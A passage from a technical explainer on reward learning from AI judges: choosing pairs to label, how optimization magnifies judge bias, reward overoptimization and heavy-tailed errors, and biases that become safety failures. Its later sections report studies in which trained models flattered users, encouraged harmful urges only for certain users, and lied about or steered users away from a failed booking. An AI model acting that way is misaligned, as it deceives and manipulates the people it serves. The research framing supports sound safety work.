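$$b_{\text{selected}} = b_{\text{pool}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\big[(\omega(z)-1)\,(q(z)-p(z))\,X(z)\big]$$

where $b$ is the directional bias, $q$ and $p$ are the judge's and people's probabilities of choosing the first response, and $X$ is the difference in features. In the example, $\omega$ is 0.4 for casual questions and 1.6 for technical ones, so the bias for length goes from 0 to −0.06. The last term disappears if selection has nothing to do with the judge's errors. Active selection usually favours unusual or difficult pairs, where errors may well be different.

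If the developer selects pairs at random with known probabilities, weighting each label by the inverse of its pair's probability makes the labeled sample representative of the pool. But the weights add noise, and they can't help if a rule always selects the highest-ranked pairs, because the rest have no chance of being selected. Du and colleagues instead estimate the judge's deviation along with the reward.

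### Separating the reward from the judge's deviation

They assume that people and the judge share a reward but that the judge adds something of its own:

$$p(z) = \sigma\big(X(z)\cdot\theta\big), \qquad q(z) = \sigma\big(X(z)\cdot\theta + W(z)\cdot a\big)$$

The weights $\theta$ describe what people value. The features $W$ describe how the judge's preferences may differ from people's, and the weights $a$ determine how strongly they differ. In the length example, $W$ could be the length difference, with opposite signs for casual and technical questions. The developer learns $W$ from earlier comparisons that have both human and judge labels, then estimates $\theta$ and $a$ together from new labels of both kinds.

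Estimating $a$ uses up some of the information in the judge's labels. Suppose $\theta$ and $a$ are single numbers, and the judge is about equally likely to prefer either response in every pair. The judge's log odds are $4\theta + 2a$ on chat questions and $2\theta - 4a$ on coding questions. If $a$ were known, a chat label would carry four times as much information about $\theta$ as a coding label, so a rule that ignores the deviation would buy only chat labels. But those labels can be used to estimate only the sum $4\theta + 2a$, which many combinations of $\theta$ and $a$ can produce, so they contain no usable information about what people want.

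The information that remains after estimating the deviation is

$$I_{\text{eff}} = R - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

Here $R$ is the raw information about $\theta$, $D$ is the information about $a$, and $C$ measures how similarly changes in $\theta$ and $a$ affect the labels. With chat labels alone, $R$ is 4, $C$ is 2 and $D$ is 1 per label, which leaves no information about $\theta$. With two thirds chat and one third coding, $R$ falls to 3, but 2.78 remains. Human labels add to $R$ without adding to $C$ or $D$, because they contain no judge deviation.

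The choice of $W$ matters as much as the choice of pairs. In a simulation with 3,840 labels of each kind, the loss was 0.70 in scaled units with the right deviation feature and only 0.76 with an unnecessary feature added. When $W$ was flexible enough to reproduce any change in the reward, the judge labels became useless and the loss was 4.0. Leaving out the deviation gave a loss of 27.6. A few plausible features are therefore much safer than none, and safer than a model that can fit every judge label as bias.

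### The selection rule

Du and colleagues call their method nuisance-adjusted optimal design, since statisticians call a quantity like $a$, which has to be estimated but is not of interest, a nuisance parameter. It picks the pairs that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}\big(G\, I_{\text{eff}}^{-1}\big)$$

The inverse of $I_{\text{eff}}$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the reward weights, and the matrix $G$ measures how much an error in each weight would change the policy. If all likely responses to the same prompt have the same length, an error in the length weight does not change the policy, so $G$ does not count it. The trace, written tr, adds up the result over all directions. For a large sample and a correct model, Du and colleagues prove that this trace, divided by the number of judge labels, is the lowest worst-case loss that any estimator can achieve near the true weights,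 and they construct an estimator that achieves it.

In practice the developer has a pool of unlabelled comparisons and can afford judge labels on some of them. The method works as follows:

1. Fit $\theta$ and $a$ to earlier labels, and use them to predict the information that each comparison would add.
2. Give every comparison a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to the number of labels to buy. Adjust them to minimize the criterion, using an algorithm that repeatedly moves towards the best set of comparisons under the current weights.
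3. Take the comparisons with the largest weights, and swap some for others where that lowers the criterion.
4. Fix the selection before buying any of its labels, then fit the reward and the deviation together.

The procedure chooses pairs only for the judge. The exact labels come from a separate sample.

### The Chatbot Arena test

Du and colleagues tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 open-weight judges. They tried 15 budgets, each combining 32 to 512 new human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated the experiment on 15 random splits of the data. The reward and the judge's deviation each had only two features, derived from text embeddings.

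Regret is the loss in reward (after the KL penalty) from using a policy based on the learned weights instead of the best policy. The table gives the average regret over all judges, budgets and divisions.

| Choice of judge-labelled pairs | Regret (units of 0.001) | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| None, new human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Pairs with the most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
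| None, earlier labels only | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Matched design, which ignores the deviation when selecting | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Raw information, without policy weighting | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The matched design is the fairest comparison because it differs from the adjusted design only in how it selects pairs, and both estimate the judge's deviation afterwards. The adjusted design had 29% lower regret and did better in 14 of the 15 divisions. Selecting the most uncertain pairs, a popular approach to active learning, did much worse than selecting at random.

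The much larger gap from the policy that used only human labels is less impressive than it looks. That policy did worse than one that used no new labels, which suggests that the main problem was fitting weights to as few as 32 noisy labels. A fit that stayed closer to the earlier estimate might have closed much of the gap.

The three methods were almost equally accurate at predicting new human choices, at 58.27% for the adjusted design, 58.21% for the matched design and 58.22% for random selection. The adjusted design's gain over random selection is within the margin of error. Accuracy can miss real improvements in the reward because it changes only when the predicted winner changes, but it is a more direct measure than regret. Du and colleagues computed regret against a reference reward fitted to earlier human labels, because the true reward is unknown. The features came from the same earlier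 data, so a method could have low regret partly because it repeats errors in the reference.

Those earlier data are also the largest cost left out of the budgets. The researchers learned the features from 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels, which would cost about \$43,300 at the running example's prices, more than twice the \$20,000 available.

The matched design can outperform the adjusted design when there are fewer earlier paired labels. In a simulation with 960 new labels of each kind, the matched design had the lower loss with 240 or 480 earlier paired labels. The two designs performed equally well with 960, and the adjusted design was better with 1,920. An error in the learned deviation features leads the adjusted design to choose the wrong pairs, and collecting more new labels does not fix the features. The Arena test had at least eight times as many earlier pairs as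 new judge labels, so it is weak evidence about projects that start without such a history.

The benefit also depends on the judge. It was largest for three weak judges whose deviation was hard to separate from human preferences under the matched design. There was no benefit for Llama 3 70B Instruct, whose deviation was easier to separate. The benefit also shrank as the number of judge labels grew. With 512 human and 1,024 judge labels, the adjusted and matched designs were statistically indistinguishable.

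At \$0.05 per label, 1,024 judge labels cost only \$51. A developer with a cheap judge and few paired labels from earlier projects is probably better off buying more judge labels on random pairs than carefully choosing a few pairs to label. Careful selection becomes more attractive when each judgement is expensive, for example because the judge reasons at length or runs code, and when earlier projects have left thousands of paired labels on similar prompts.

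## How stronger optimization magnifies a fixed bias

The methods described so far measure a judge's bias on responses like those of the reference policy. Training then moves the policy towards whatever the judge overrates. A bias that does little harm at first can cancel the whole benefit of training by the end, even though the judge has not changed.

### A judge that likes long answers

Suppose every response has a quality $q$ and a length $l$, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions under the reference policy. People want quality and dislike answers that are unusually long or short, so the true reward is $q - l^2/2$. The judge's labels favor long answers, and the proxy reward learned from them is $q + 0.6\,l$.

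As before, the optimal policy reweights responses exponentially, here by $e^{(q+0.6l)/\beta}$. For a standard normal variable, multiplying the density by $e^{tq}$ moves the mean by $t$ and leaves the spread alone. Writing $t = 1/\beta$, average quality therefore rises by $t$ and average length by $0.6t$. Moving a standard normal mean by $m$ costs $m^2/2$ nats, so the total cost is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{t^2 + 0.36\,t^2}{2} = 0.68\,t^2$$

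The average of $l^2$ grows from 1 to $1 + 0.36t^2$, which gives

$$\text{change in proxy reward} = 1.36\,t, \qquad \text{change in true reward} = t - 0.18\,t^2$$

The benefit grows in proportion to $t$, while the harm grows in proportion to $t^2$. True reward peaks at $t = 2.8$, which corresponds to about 5.2 nats. Doubling $t$ from there quadruples that figure to about 21 nats and eliminates the gain in true reward.

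| KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Average length | Correlation of proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 5.2 | 3.78 | 1.39 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.22 | 1.19 | 2.30 | −0.13 |
| 21 | 7.56 | 0 | 3.33 | −0.24 |
| 40 | 10.43 | −2.92 | 4.60 | −0.32 |

The last column explains the turning point. For any policy of this exponential form, with proxy reward $\hat r$ and true reward $r$,

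$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r, \hat r)$$

Slightly stronger optimization raises the true reward as long as the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated among the responses the policy currently writes. An audit on the reference policy measures only the first row, where the response with the higher true reward also gets the higher proxy reward in about 80% of pairs. That would look respectable for a judge, but by 5.2 nats the correlation is gone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a related point about judges and labellers who favour agreement with the user: average rewards determine the direction of the effect under weak optimization, but the highest-scoring responses can reverse it under strong optimization.

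If the judge's weight on length is $a$ instead of 0.6, the peak comes at $(1+a^2)/(2a^4)$ nats, and the best gain is $1/(2a^2)$. Halving the bias from 0.6 to 0.3 moves the peak to 67 nats and quadruples the best gain to 5.6. Raising the bias from 0.6 to 0.9 moves the peak to 1.4 nats. An error in measuring the bias therefore causes a much larger error in how much optimization pressure a developer considers safe.

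A small exact dataset produces random errors instead of a consistent bias. Suppose it gives the right weight to length but also gives small random weights to many features that people don't care about. If the squares of those weights add up to 2, with the weight on quality set to 1, the KL divergence is $1.5t^2$ nats and true reward rises by the full $t$. At 1 nat the policy gains 0.82, less than the 0.95 from judge labels. At 5.2 nats it gains 1.87, compared with 1.39 from judge labels. The two are equal at about 2.2 nats, so with the same budget and the same judge, biased labels can be the better choice for a lightly trained policy but the worse one for a heavily trained policy.

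### The same curve in experiments

In the quality–length model, let $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. The change in true reward is then

$$1.21\,d - 0.265\,d^2 = d\,(1.21 - 0.265\,d)$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had found a curve of this form in the first careful measurements of overoptimization, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels.

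The researchers then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, at a cost of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it from data with $n$ up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, about 10 nats. Under the reinforcement learning formula the decline is more gradual, and the gain disappears at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence instead of four times. That formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small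 changes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy reward, so a peak at 5 nats under one method is a poor guide to the peak under another. Within one method, larger proxies and those trained on more data were more robust, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

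All the labels in this study were exact, since the gold model supplied them and defined the true reward. The decline came from what the proxies failed to learn from a finite dataset. So random errors in practice, unlike those in the example above, don't all fall on harmless features. A biased judge adds a second source of error, which the study leaves out. Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and what people want as the study's main limitation.

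The same curve appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using three direct methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. With weak penalties, the best policy often appeared after training on only a quarter of the data.

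The formula from reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the quality–length model, fitted about equally well, so the experiments do not show which is correct. Small models overoptimized sooner, and differences in response length explained more of their learned rewards. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so length was not the only feature the policies exploited.

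AI judges show the same pattern, and accuracy on a fixed dataset predicts it poorly. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on stories written by people. During training, the policies wrote new stories and the judges chose between them. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak.

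In one run, the policy's gold Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The judge used to train it had agreed with the gold judge on about 83% of the fixed pairs. At the same step, a policy trained with the original, untuned version of that judge was rated 542, although that version agreed with the gold judge on only 60% of pairs. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so Raychev and colleagues cannot conclude that the reasoning itself was the cause. The gold judge learned from Reddit votes and may misjudge stories written by heavily optimized policies.

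True reward often rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward still ranks responses perfectly, so the constant never harms best-of-$n$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true reward can change under best-of-$n$ and similar methods: it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper states a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once if it is bounded and non-negative.

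That statement is too broad. Suppose the proxy reward $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is $1 + \sin(\log(-\log u))$, which always lies between 0 and 2. Integrating over the best of $n$ samples gives an expected true reward of about

$$1 - 0.52\,\sin(\log n + 0.30)$$

which keeps rising and falling as $n$ grows. The conclusion does hold if the average true reward at each proxy score itself turns at most once. A developer who sees true reward start to fall would usually be right to stop, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will never recover.

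### How much pressure the data can support

The fitted formulas leave open how the safe amount of pressure depends on the number of labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

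The theory treats responses as a large collection of items whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy receives the comparisons and the list of relevant responses, then picks one.

$K$ imposes the same limit as in the quality–length model. Raising the mean of a normal variable by $t$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $t^2/2$ nats, so a divergence of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even when the rewards are known perfectly.

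The limit from $M$ concerns what the policy can know. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the policy has no reason to expect any other response to be better than average. At best it finds the highest reward among the compared responses that are relevant, about $2pM$ of them. The largest of $m$ normal draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, because extreme values are so rare. The gain therefore cannot exceed

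$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

however strong the optimization. Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to both limits. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and ranks the whole group. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant ones at random and picks the highest-ranked. For large budgets this comes within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the upper limit.

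They recommend letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one adds risk with no achievable gain. If every response is relevant, the limit from the data is $4.2\sigma$ with 4,000 labels and $5.2\sigma$ with 400,000. A hundred times as many labels therefore raise the limit by 23% and justify increasing $K$ by only 4.6 nats.

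To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of the responses that imitates the optimal KL-penalized policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any level of optimization pressure. The table shows the share of variation in these peaks that each of four formulas explains.

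| Proxy and labels (best-of-$n$) | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly show that returns to more labels diminish quickly. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because each fit has only ten points and $\log M$ fits almost as well, even slightly better in one row. Even if the curve is right, the proof may not explain why, since the test responses never appeared in any comparison. Taken literally, the theory implies that a policy can gain nothing from such responses. The proxies gained because they had learned features that carry over between prompts, which the theory represents only loosely through $p$.

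The law also gives no reason to optimize harder after buying more judge labels. None of the experiments included a judge with a systematic bias. In the noisy tests, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, but they still count as exact labels because the flips were random and most common when two responses had similar rewards.

In the quality–length model, following the advice with judge labels makes the policy worse. A pressure of 9.0 nats, which 4,000 labels would justify, gives a gain of 1.26. Raising it to 13.6 nats for 400,000 labels lowers the gain to 0.87. Both gains are below the 1.39 available at 5.2 nats. With a biased judge, the peak depends on the size of the bias, and $M$ no longer affects it once the random error is small.

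In the theory, stronger optimization does not lower the expected true reward, though it eventually stops helping. The proxy is the average true reward of each response given all the comparisons, so the expected proxy reward of the chosen response equals its expected true reward. True reward can fall only if the proxy comes to overestimate the responses the policy selects. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold rewards were not exactly normally distributed, and they leave tests with human labels and trained policies to future work.

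### When the error stays in proportion

Whether true reward keeps rising, levels off or falls depends on how the error is distributed and how it relates to quality. In the mildest case, the proxy is the true reward $V$ plus an independent error $X$, and both are normal with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward of a response with proxy reward $u$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X = u] = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V)+\text{Var}(X)}\;u$$

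If the two variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is a real gain in gold reward, however strong the optimization. Stronger optimization therefore always raises the gold reward, though by less than the proxy score. Since the gold rewards in their experiments did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be some other effect. They mainly suspect that the proxy has learned a rule, such as "longer is better", that stops being true outside its training data.

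Independence isn't necessary for this steady improvement. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the true reward and the error be jointly normal with covariance $c$. The title refers to the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. When the researchers keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold $m$, the expected true reward is approximately

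$$\frac{\text{Var}(V) + c}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X) + 2c}\;m$$

They assume that the true reward varies more than the error, which keeps the numerator positive. Without that assumption, the numerator can be negative. For example, if the true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and more pressure makes the policy worse from the start. This could happen with a judge that strongly favours a style that poor answers tend to have.

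The correlation between proxy and true reward also vanishes among responses above the threshold, even when their average true reward keeps growing. A judge that cannot rank a policy's best responses may therefore still have improved the policy, so a developer should check the average true reward as well as the judge's accuracy.

The error in the quality–length model is $0.6\,l + l^2/2$, so the model is not jointly normal. The squared term makes the error grow faster than the true gain. An audit at the reference policy would have trouble detecting that term if it fitted only linear effects.

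### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the KL penalty can fail when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, because a policy can earn a huge proxy reward from a tiny share of its responses.

Suppose the share of reference responses with a proxy reward above $x$ is $x^{-3}$. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time can raise the average proxy reward by at least 10 points with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead produces responses scoring above 100,000, it needs only one in 10,000 for the same gain, and the divergence can be as low as 0.0024 nats. The required divergence approaches zero as the scores become more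 extreme. If the share above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, a 10-point gain would require at least 7.6 nats.

Since 99.99% of the policy's responses are unchanged, its true reward hardly changes, as long as the true reward has no heavy tail. "Catastrophic" here means that training barely improves the true reward even though the proxy reward is enormous and the KL divergence looks safe. The policy need not become worse than the reference policy.

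This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward, but the paper's reassuring result does. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then true reward grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. The quality–length model shows that light tails don't guarantee safety without independence. Its error is light-tailed by this definition, yet true reward falls without limit because the same long answers produce both the error and the loss of true reward.

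Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which optimization drives the average true reward toward zero, its minimum. The true reward is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst responses. In one version, responses with an error above $m$ have an average true reward of $1/m^2$, so selecting for larger errors lowers the true reward. Lighter error tails make it fall faster in this example. Knowing the tail of the error is therefore not enough to predict how bad the outcome will be.

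Kwa and colleagues also examined two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also scored 16,000 chat model responses with the larger model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for strings with very high rewards found none worth exploiting, because using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and add only about 0.02 to the average reward.

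These measurements make the version of the problem that needs little KL divergence seem unlikely for those two models. However, 16,000 sampled responses provide little evidence about events rarer than one in 16,000, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The theorem shows only that a bad policy exists, not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence.

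A bounded reward prevents the problem, and many AI judges give one, such as a score from 1 to 10. Converting a judge's probabilities into log odds removes this protection, because log odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. Best-of-$n$ is also safer, since it needs roughly a billion samples to find a one-in-a-billion response. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward under best-of-$n$ grows at most as a power of $\log n$. Neither protection prevents the slower decline in the quality–length model.

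### Large outcome spaces

If a policy falls back to the reference policy's level, training has failed, but the result is hardly a disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes ordinary failure from catastrophe using two reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI system. The orthogonal value is what they would get if the world followed a course unrelated to their preferences. It is usually far lower than the baseline because people have long shaped the world to suit themselves. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the baseline, while performance becomes catastrophic as it approaches the orthogonal value.

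*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a capable enough system will usually cause a catastrophe if it maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes. In the paper's setup, a designer specifies a proxy reward, and the system then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. A random plan is mostly harmless, because doing serious damage takes competence.

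Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain if the system is to stay above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$:

$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, v\big)$$

$p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the system could deliberately bring about any particular outcome. The number $v$ is slightly above the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward. $D$, the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$, measures how hard it is to single out a safe outcome. The first factor arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If the best safe outcome is out of reach, the proxy must rank another safe one next, and so on down a list about $1/p_{\text{att}}$ outcomes long.

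With a threshold of 0.5, a $v$ of 0.01 and a $p_{\text{att}}$ of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no label conveys at most one bit, so exact labels alone would cost over \$11 million. Judge labels are cheaper, but together they cannot convey more about people's preferences than the judge contains. Pretraining text also counts towards the total, which makes a few million bits seem more attainable for a judge built on a language model. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, perhaps terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes for an agent that maintains a company's software.

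The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Real preferences are related, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. The researchers therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome. They argue that grouping hardly helps if the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible.

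That is the weakest step in the argument. If the groups are broad, such as "the power stays on and nobody tampers with the safety limits", a capable system can probably reach some outcome in the good group in almost any environment. With a $p_{\text{att}}$ of one half, the bound in the example falls from 2.3 million bits to about five. The practical danger then depends on whether a judge can recognize which outcomes belong to the good group when a system presents outcomes unlike any the judge has seen, which the theorem does not address.

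Two further assumptions limit how far the result applies to preference training. The designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment, so later feedback cannot correct it. The system also maximizes the proxy without restraint, whereas a KL penalty keeps a policy from maximizing it fully. Marklund and colleagues treat limited optimization separately and prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure does better than an uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies perform better than others in the real environment. The proof shows that a useful level of pressure exists but not how to find it for a particular judge.

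## Biases that become safety failures

Most judge biases only make the policy's answers worse. If a judge overrates bold text, the policy uses too much of it, users complain, and the developer changes the judge's instructions. Position bias does even less harm when the answers are shown in random order, because a policy can't choose whether its answer appears first.

A bias becomes dangerous when it favours harmful behaviour that the policy can learn, and training can make that behaviour common before anyone notices. The danger is greater if the harm is too rare for the audit to find, if the judge and the policy share blind spots, or if the policy's own outputs shape the labels it later trains on.

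### A direction the policy can take

Suppose a share $p$ of the reference policy's responses contain flattery, and the proxy reward scores them higher than the rest by $\Delta$. With a KL penalty of $\beta$, the optimal policy produces flattery in a share

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

If $p$ is zero, it stays zero, so a judge that would reward blackmail does no damage as long as the policy never attempts it. But if a tenth of responses are flattering, a reward advantage of 0.2 raises their share to 45% at $\beta = 0.1$, even though that advantage corresponds to winning only 55% of head-to-head comparisons.

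Language models already flatter people sometimes, and people often like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o that reached all users on April 25, 2025, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

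A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, and the user signal scores it 0.5 higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.08 higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, training nearly halves the odds of flattery under the first weights and more than doubles them under the second.

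OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so they partly shared the bias they were meant to detect. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched the model anyway. It began the rollback on April 28.

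Clicks are approximate labels for what serves users over time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says each change may have contributed. OpenAI doesn't separate their effects, so the clicks probably contributed, but it's unclear how much.

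### Harms too rare for the audit

Now suppose a harmful behaviour appears in 1 of 10,000 responses from the reference policy. If the developer spends the whole \$20,000 on exact labels for 4,000 single responses, the probability that none of them contains the harm is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{4000} \approx e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$$

With 4,000 comparisons, people see 8,000 responses, and the probability that they see no example is still 45%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 30,000 responses, or 15,000 comparisons, which cost \$75,000.

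If no response in the audit sample shows this behaviour, the estimated directional bias for it is zero, and correcting the judge's average leaves its error on the behaviour unchanged. The corrected average can still be very accurate, because even if the judge gets every comparison with a harmful response wrong, its overall win rate shifts by at most 0.02 percentage points.

The harmful behaviour appears more often in training than in the audit. Among 300,000 comparisons labelled by the judge, about 60 responses would be harmful. A separate reward model might learn little from 60 examples, but a judge that scores responses directly during training applies its preference whenever the behaviour appears. The table uses the formula above, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting share of 0.01%.

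| Reward advantage of the harmful response | How often it wins a comparison | Share of responses after training | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.07% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 9.9% | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 69% | 5.7 |

The harm can become 150 times as common while adding only 0.06 nats of KL divergence, far too little to stand out in the total for a training run. The table gives the optimal policy, which a short run may never reach because reinforcement learning has to sample a behaviour before it can reward it. Here, that takes 10,000 responses on average.

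Rates this low are realistic. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. These are rates of risky situations, so harmful replies to them must be rarer still. OpenAI therefore adds tests built from difficult cases. On more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time according to an automated grader, compared with 27% for the previous version. Such tests can measure only the rare failures that someone has thought to test for.

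A harm can also be absent from the audit because training has not created it yet. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which behaved well in almost all their scenarios, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as drug use, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging the urge.

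Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their urges, it learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions. It gave them that encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A random audit of 400 conversations before training would have included about eight of these users, but almost certainly no harmful advice. After training, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because those tests lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

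Williams and colleagues simulated the feedback with other language models and chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. The experiment shows that a policy can harm only the people whose labels reward the harm, but not how many real users would give such labels.

They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in a scenario where a booking tool had failed, it changed the form of the deception. The model had told users that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, but with it the model learned to talk them out of the trip. The filter caught most of the lies but missed the subtler attempts to dissuade users, so training favoured those.

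### Blind spots that judge and policy share

A judge that misses a random tenth of the policy's mistakes still penalizes every kind of mistake on average. If the judge instead makes the same factual error as the policy, it rewards that error every time.

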